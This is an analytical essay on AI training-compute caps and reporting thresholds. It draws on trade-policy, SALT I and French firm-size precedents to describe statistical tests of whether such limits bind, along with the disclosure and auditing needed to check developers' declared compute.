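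The effect is modest, but it comes from the promise itself, not from any cut in the tariffs Australia charged. In an earlier version of the paper, *Exporting under trade policy uncertainty* (2011), Handley found that reducing uncertainty increased trade at least as much as cutting Australia's actual tariffs.

His doctoral thesis, also called *Exporting Under Trade Policy Uncertainty*, examines Portugal's entry into the European Community in 1986. Portuguese exporters already had preferential access to the Community's market, but membership made that access more secure. Handley used data on individual firms and found that more of them began exporting there than would have if the Community had only lowered its tariffs. Membership reduced the estimated probability of a return to higher tariffs by up to 24%. Handley and Limao conclude in *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty* that such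 agreements can be valuable to exporters even when existing tariffs are low or zero.

The largest estimate concerns China. Before China joined the WTO in 2001, the United States charged ordinary tariffs on Chinese goods but could return each year to the very high rates of the 1930 Smoot-Hawley Act. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2013) estimates that ending this threat can explain 22–30% of Chinese exports to the United States after China joined. The estimate has to rely on a model to separate the threat's effect from other changes at the time. Australia is also a closer parallel to a high cap, because the Chinese case is mainly about removing an extreme threat.

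A tariff ceiling restrains a government, and exporters invest more because it protects them from a bad outcome. A training cap restrains the companies whose behaviour it is meant to change, and it gives them a reason to invest less by ruling out very large runs. The trade studies therefore show that firms respond to promises about future policy, but we can't use them to estimate how strongly a developer would respond to a distant cap.

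The closest equivalent in AI policy would be a promise not to tighten rules beyond a certain level. If investors believed that Congress would never lower a cap of 10^27 FLOP, they might consider a data centre for runs below that size a safer investment than they do with no law. A federal law that overrode stricter state laws could have the same effect. In either case, the limit could lead companies to build more computing capacity.

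A high cap might also reassure rivals. If two governments each feared that the other would suddenly do a training run a hundred times larger than any before it, a cap that both trusted would rule that out. Each might then feel less need to hurry its own developers, even if neither was near the cap. But the trade studies concern commitments that exporters apparently believed, and no comparable record exists for an agreement on AI training.

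### Missile launchers and warheads

The SALT I talks ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles at those already operating or under construction. It therefore had a headroom of about 1, not a wide margin like RGGI's cap. The Treaty Archive gives these limits:

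| | Land-based launchers | Submarine launchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 656 | 1,710 |
| Soviet Union | 1,618 | 740 | 2,358 |

The freeze probably required little of the United States at first, because its numbers had not risen since 1967. It may have mattered more to the Soviet Union, which had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Either country could add submarine launchers up to an agreed level if it dismantled older ones.

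The agreement didn't limit warheads or bombers, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains. The United States was already equipping its missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that could each hit a different target. A country with 1,710 launchers could go from 1,710 warheads to 5,130 by putting three on each missile instead of one, and still comply fully with the freeze.

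The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* concludes that continued growth in warhead numbers seriously undercut the value of both SALT I and its successor. The freeze probably didn't cause that growth, because the United States had successfully tested MIRVs before the talks opened in late 1969. It was then about five years ahead of the Soviet Union. Negotiators did limit some other ways of building a stronger force. They banned converting light-missile launchers into heavy-missile ones, and they agreed that neither side would enlarge its silos by more than 10–15%, according to NTI, a research organisation on nuclear security.

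A limit on the number of units is much less effective if each unit can do more. Better algorithms have a similar effect under a training cap. A training cap may be even less effective than a limit on missiles, because the weight a missile can lift limits how many warheads it can carry, and nobody knows of a similar limit on algorithmic efficiency that developers are close to reaching.

Launchers were also much easier to count than training compute. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, but the photographs couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile. Training compute is more like the warheads, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, or whether three months of work went into one run or ten. Two governments could check a limit on the number of large data centres partly from space, but to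 check a cap of 10^27 FLOP on each run, they would need inspectors inside the buildings or trustworthy records of what the chips had done.

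## How to test whether a ceiling binds

Whether a ceiling binds depends on what developers would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Outsiders can look for indirect evidence in how the gap between compute use and the ceiling changes over time, whether models cluster just below the ceiling, how covered developers compare with others, what developers would pay for a higher ceiling, and which plans they cancel or shrink. Each test has a common source of error.

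### Headroom over time

To track headroom, an outsider needs the date and size of each record-breaking run, with compute counted the same way for all of them. Suppose a government caps runs at 10^27 FLOP when the largest is 10^26 and runs have been growing threefold a year. On that trend, the largest run reaches 9 × 10^26 after two years. If it then stays just below the cap for two more years, although the trend would have taken it to about 8 × 10^27, the cap is the likely cause. If growth instead stops at 3 × 10^26, when the cap is still more than three times the largest run, something else is probably the cause.

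Growth can also slow near a ceiling by coincidence. No government has adopted Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, so it can serve as a placebo. By Epoch AI's estimates, the cap was about 48 times the training compute of GPT-4 in March 2023, but only 2.2 times that of Grok 3 in February 2025. Growth in the largest run's compute then dropped from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold or less. If a government had adopted the cap in March 2025, developers would have appeared to slow down because they were approaching it.

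### Bunching just below the line

Economists have a more precise method for studying thresholds in tax and labour law. They count the people at each income or the firms at each size, fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, and extend the curve across it. An excess over the curve just below the threshold and a shortage just above it suggest that people or firms adjusted to stay under. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of this research, distinguishes kinks, where the cost of each further unit rises, from notches, where crossing the threshold changes the total cost at once. A trigger threshold is a notch because its duties take effect together.

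In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms and found that the number of firms falls sharply between 49 and 50 employees.

The same method could work for AI models if there is a reasonable way to predict how many should be in each size range, and Kumar and Manning provide one. In their data, models in one size range received between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total as models a tenth the size. Each of the larger models used ten times as much, so the two groups contained roughly equal numbers of models. Without a threshold, we would therefore expect about as many models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as in any other twofold size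 range near the frontier.

Suppose four other doublings of training compute contain 32 models, an average of 8 each, and the doubling just below 10^26 contains 14. Under a Poisson model, the standard description of how counts of independent events vary, the probability of 14 or more models when 8 are expected is about 3%. Small changes in the assumptions make this apparently strong evidence much weaker.

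| Assumption | Chance of a result this unusual |
|---|---|
| 8 models expected, 14 observed | 3% |
| The true expected number is 10 | 14% |
| Models come in pairs that share a training run, so 4 pairs expected and 7 observed | 11% |
| Someone tries eight independent combinations of line, band and counting rule | 24% that at least one looks this unusual |

Errors in the compute estimates make it even harder to detect a cluster of models just below a threshold. Garicano and colleagues show that in their model, the bulge of firms below a size threshold becomes almost impossible to see if the typical error in firm size is about 65% instead of about 16%. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If those errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP has less than a one-in-three chance of an estimate between 5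 × 10^25 and 10^26. Six extra models that stopped there would then add, on average, at most two to the count in that range, and a count of 10 where 8 were expected could easily be due to chance.

A trigger with light duties would also cause very little bunching. At the invented compliance cost of $2 million used earlier, developers would gain by trimming a run only if their preferred size was less than 17% above California's line of 10^26. With 8 models per doubling of compute, fewer than two models would fall in that range. An outsider who finds no bunching at 10^26 therefore learns almost nothing about whether developers trim their runs.

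Even clear bunching may come from how people report the amount being measured. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American subsidy for low-paid workers, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion can explain that pattern.

The French spike seems to have a similar cause. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from its payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, the spike disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their size rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Ordinary carelessness would not explain why firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

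A developer that used 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could leave out the compute spent on synthetic data and declare 9.9 × 10^25, just under a threshold of 10^26. If several developers did this, the declared figures would bunch below the threshold even though nobody had trained a smaller model. The rule would still change who carries the duties. In France, for example, the share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when their declared size passed 49 employees.

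### Comparing developers inside and outside the rule

If a rule covers only some developers, the others give an idea of what would have happened without it. This test needs the sizes of both groups' training runs before and after adoption. The numbers in this invented example are the growth in each group's largest run.

| | Two years before the rule | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 9x | 4x |
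| Other developers | 12x | 8x |

Growth among the other developers fell by a third. If covered developers had slowed in the same proportion, growth in their runs would have fallen from 9x to 6x. It fell to 4x, so the rule may have made their largest runs a third smaller. Someone who looked only at covered developers would have attributed the whole drop to the rule.

The main danger is a poor comparison group. The study of French manufacturers in Europe's carbon market worked because similar firms stayed outside the market, but almost every company that can afford a frontier training run operates under the same few laws. DeepSeek is a weak comparison because American chip controls were also holding back Chinese developers in October 2025, when its latest models were still below 10^26 FLOP, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Another possible comparison group is developers above 10^26 FLOP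 with less than $500 million in revenue, which have lighter duties under SB 53. But few companies that small can train at that scale, because a run costs about $140 million at the prices used earlier.

Developers the rule doesn't cover may also react to it. If they buy chips that covered developers no longer want, their runs grow faster and the rule's effect looks larger than it is. A rush to train before the rule starts also exaggerates the effect, because it raises growth beforehand and lowers it afterwards.

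### What developers would pay

One could also look for a cap's shadow price in actual payments. Suppose a regulator caps training runs at 10^27 FLOP but sells permission to train at 2 × 10^27 FLOP for $100 million. The additional computing costs about $1.4 billion at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. If a developer buys permission, the larger run must be worth at least $100 million more to it than a run at the cap, after paying for the additional computing. If nobody buys permission, the cap may still cost each developer up to $100 million.

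None of the compute rules described so far lets developers buy exemptions. The closest equivalent is the EU's procedure for arguing that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk. The European Commission could publish how many providers try it and how much evidence they submit. The H200 applications show that the number of requests can be misleading when making one takes almost no effort.

Lobbying costs money, but it is hard to infer from that spending how much a company values a higher cap. If a company spends $5 million on lobbying to raise a cap and thinks this raises the chance of success by two percentage points, it must value the change at $250 million or more. If it thinks the chance rises by 20 points, that figure falls to $25 million. Companies also lobby about several things at once. SB 53's opponents won lower fines and the removal of audits, while the compute threshold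 stayed the same. A company may even lobby for a tighter limit because the limit would hurt a rival more than itself, as Sacks suspects Anthropic of doing.

Whether companies relocate helps show if a ceiling binds only when moving would exempt them from the rule. Kumar and Manning note that the EU would not regulate models that developers train and release only outside the EU. A developer could therefore avoid the EU's requirements by keeping a model off the EU market, but moving its headquarters would not help while it still sold the model there.

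Researchers can also estimate a threshold's cost from the sizes firms choose. Garicano and colleagues inferred from the number of French firms on each side of the 50-employee line that the rules cost firms above it as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, think the cost may be lower, because a firm that reports 49 employees on its tax form but actually has more gives up no growth. They also followed firms over time and compared those above and below the line, finding signs of only limited effects on performance or growth.

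Garicano and colleagues also tried the payroll data and found similar costs, because their estimate relies mainly on the lower number of firms at every size above 50. The 2.3% figure therefore doesn't depend mainly on the spike. It also relies on their model of how firm sizes would be distributed without the rules, and nobody has a comparably tested model for AI training runs.

### Cancelled and resized plans

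If a cap influences investment, the effect should show up in construction schedules, chip orders, power contracts and the planned size of future training runs. To detect it, an outsider needs records from before and after the cap was adopted, and an estimate of how many projects would be delayed or cancelled anyway. About half of the American data centres due to open in 2026 faced delay or cancellation without any cap on training, so that baseline is high.

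Suppose developers had planned 20 large data centres for training runs above a new cap, and 14 are delayed when 10 would be expected without the cap. If the cap had no effect and delays were independent, the chance of at least 14 delays would be about 6%. The real chance is higher because many projects wait for the same power equipment and tend to be delayed together.

A change of design would be better evidence that a ceiling binds than a delay would. A developer that expects to stay under 10^27 FLOP could still build every data centre and fill it with chips for customers, but leave out the fast connections that let several sites work on one training run. Chip shortages would not explain that choice, though doubts about the value of very large runs might.

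The reasons a company gives for cancelling a project can overstate or understate the effect of a ceiling. A company short of money may prefer to blame regulation, while one that is negotiating with regulators may avoid mentioning it. Some plans may also go unrecorded because everyone already knew about the cap.

### When chips, power or money run out first

All five tests may fail to show whether a cap binds when developers stay far below it. Suppose two developers under a cap of 10^27 FLOP have each done a largest run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. One wanted a much larger run but couldn't get the chips. The other could have bought the chips but decided against it because of the cap. The cap binds only the second, but their records may look the same, since neither has a model near the cap or has asked for an exemption.

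One test is to compare the size of a developer's training runs with the largest run its chips would allow. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s can do about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in six months, so a company with that many would be limited by its chips before it reached the cap. A company with 300,000 could do about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time. If it keeps doing runs of 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cap is a much better explanation than a chip shortage. This test identifies developers that have more chips than the cap lets them use in one run, but not those that decided against buying more chips because of the cap.

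Repeal can also show whether a cap was binding. If a government lifts a cap and developers who had stayed far below it soon order many more chips, the cap was probably restraining them. After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the size of the largest training run grew more slowly than before. This is some evidence that the order had not been keeping runs small, although its duties were light and xAI had already pre-trained Grok 3.

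Physical limits may be enough to show that an extremely high cap does not bind. Each step of a training run takes a minimum amount of time, and larger models need more steps in sequence. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would eventually stop runs on modern chips from growing, at a level no lower than about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The delays alone would probably keep runs below a cap of 10^33 FLOP.

### Signs that a limit is nominal, and signs that it binds

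An observer who lacks the data for a proper test can still look for signs that a limit has no practical effect, but each of these signs can also appear when a limit works as intended.

| Sign that a limit is nominal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| No model is above the trigger or near the cap | Legislators acted early on purpose, to be ready for later models |
| Companies make no filings under the rule | Nothing reportable has happened yet, or the filings are confidential |
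| Forecasts and investment don't change on adoption | Investors already expected the rule, or the forecasts end before it would matter |
| Everyone who signs already complies | The agreement keeps signatories from weakening their practices, or prepares a law for everyone else |
| Officials raise the line as usage nears it | New evidence shows that models of that size are safe, or the trigger has begun to catch firms it was never meant for |

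The White House accord shows how to check the fourth sign. AI Central claimed that all six signatories already had the controls in place. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company later agreed to have its own team and an outside auditor check the safety of its models by the end of 2026. If a company hires its first outside safety auditor to meet that date, the accord has changed what the company does, and AI Central's claim is wrong about that company.

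A cap probably binds if several developers repeatedly stop within a few per cent of it while owning enough chips for larger runs. Other good signs are that developers split a project into several runs just under the cap, pay for exemptions, or move work into stages that the rule leaves out. The evidence is stronger if the same developers start larger runs soon after officials raise the cap.

Models can cluster at a cap because it limits developers or because developers treat it as a target. If they are treating it as a target, there should be unusually few models in the sizes just below the cluster.

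### Applying the signs to three limits

California's 10^26 trigger already covers the largest models, so it doesn't show the first sign. It does show the fourth, since the leading companies published safety frameworks before the law required them. There is no public evidence that the law changed anyone's training plans. The trigger therefore looks nominal as a limit on the size of training runs, though lawmakers never meant it to be one. It does work as a filter that picks out the largest models.

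No government has adopted a cap of 10^27 FLOP, so most of the signs that one binds can't be observed yet. The largest training runs are probably within a factor of two of that level or already past it, so a cap would almost immediately affect any developer that wanted to keep increasing its training compute. It would be useful for researchers to record planned run sizes and chip orders now, because they will need a baseline for comparison if a cap passes.

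A log-perplexity limit of 0.7 would show the first sign, because no base model for which OpenAI has published a score has reached that level. Bloomberg reported that Pachocki hasn't set a level for his first limit, so unchanged forecasts are little evidence of whether it would bind. Models could bunch unusually sharply at a log-perplexity limit, because developers can measure log-perplexity during training and stop at 0.701. But the bunching may be hard to detect, because OpenAI has trained only 13 base models since GPT-3.5 and other companies' scores would need to be converted before they could be compared.

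OpenAI's support for perplexity limits is ambiguous evidence of whether they bind. Sam Altman, its chief executive, endorsed them and connected them to the accord's promise of common standards (Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*). A company might support a limit because it expects the limit to constrain it little, or it might expect a serious constraint and accept it as long as its rivals face the same limit.

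### What developers would have to disclose

The most useful new data would be a compute total for each training run, counted under one rule and split into pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the training of any teacher model. Researchers could then recompute the total for any given law. The rule would also have to specify which operations count. SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), while other proposals mention only floating-point operations.

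The bunching test depends on models just below the threshold, so reporting would have to start well below it. If reporting starts at the threshold, the regulator learns only about models above it. A duty to report every run above 2 × 10^25 FLOP would cover more than two doublings of compute below California's threshold. The regulator could keep the exact totals private and publish only the number of models in each compute band. California's expert panel proposed disclosure of the compute used to automate AI research, but that would not supply these totals.

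A confidential register of planned training runs would reveal some of the runs that a cap deterred. Developers would enter the intended size before buying chips or starting a run, then record and explain any change, including cancellation. The register would miss runs that developers ruled out before making an entry.

Declared totals need to be checked against another record. French payroll records were reliable because errors in them led to heavy fines, while a wrong headcount on the tax form led to none. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be the compute logs in Dean and Larsen's reallocation plan. An auditor could add up the chip-hours logged for one run and convert them into FLOP, then calculate the FLOP again from the model's parameters and training tokens.

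Dean and Larsen think their basic method would be unreliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but claim that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That figure is for how a company divides its compute between uses, and the total for a single run might be harder or easier to verify. If the error were similar, an auditor could be confident that a run logged at 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP was below 10^26, but a run logged at 9.8 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 9.2 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26. Even good logs would therefore leave some doubt about the models closest to the threshold, which matter most for detecting bunching.

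They would also have each company publish the discrepancies its auditor couldn't resolve and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The disclosures would first appear in the company's SB 53 framework and later move to financial reports or another channel with heavier penalties for false statements.

SB 53 provides little of this. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi et al., is more optimistic and describes the law as combining company disclosures with government power to check them. Both can be right about a law in its first year, because a power to check claims doesn't produce regular audits until someone funds them and decides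 what the auditors should count.

An international cap would need more intrusive checks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them, and examine the hardware, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants and banks. Their job would be to catch forbidden runs, but they might also learn about runs that a cap had deterred, because they would see companies' records and could ask what the companies had planned to train.
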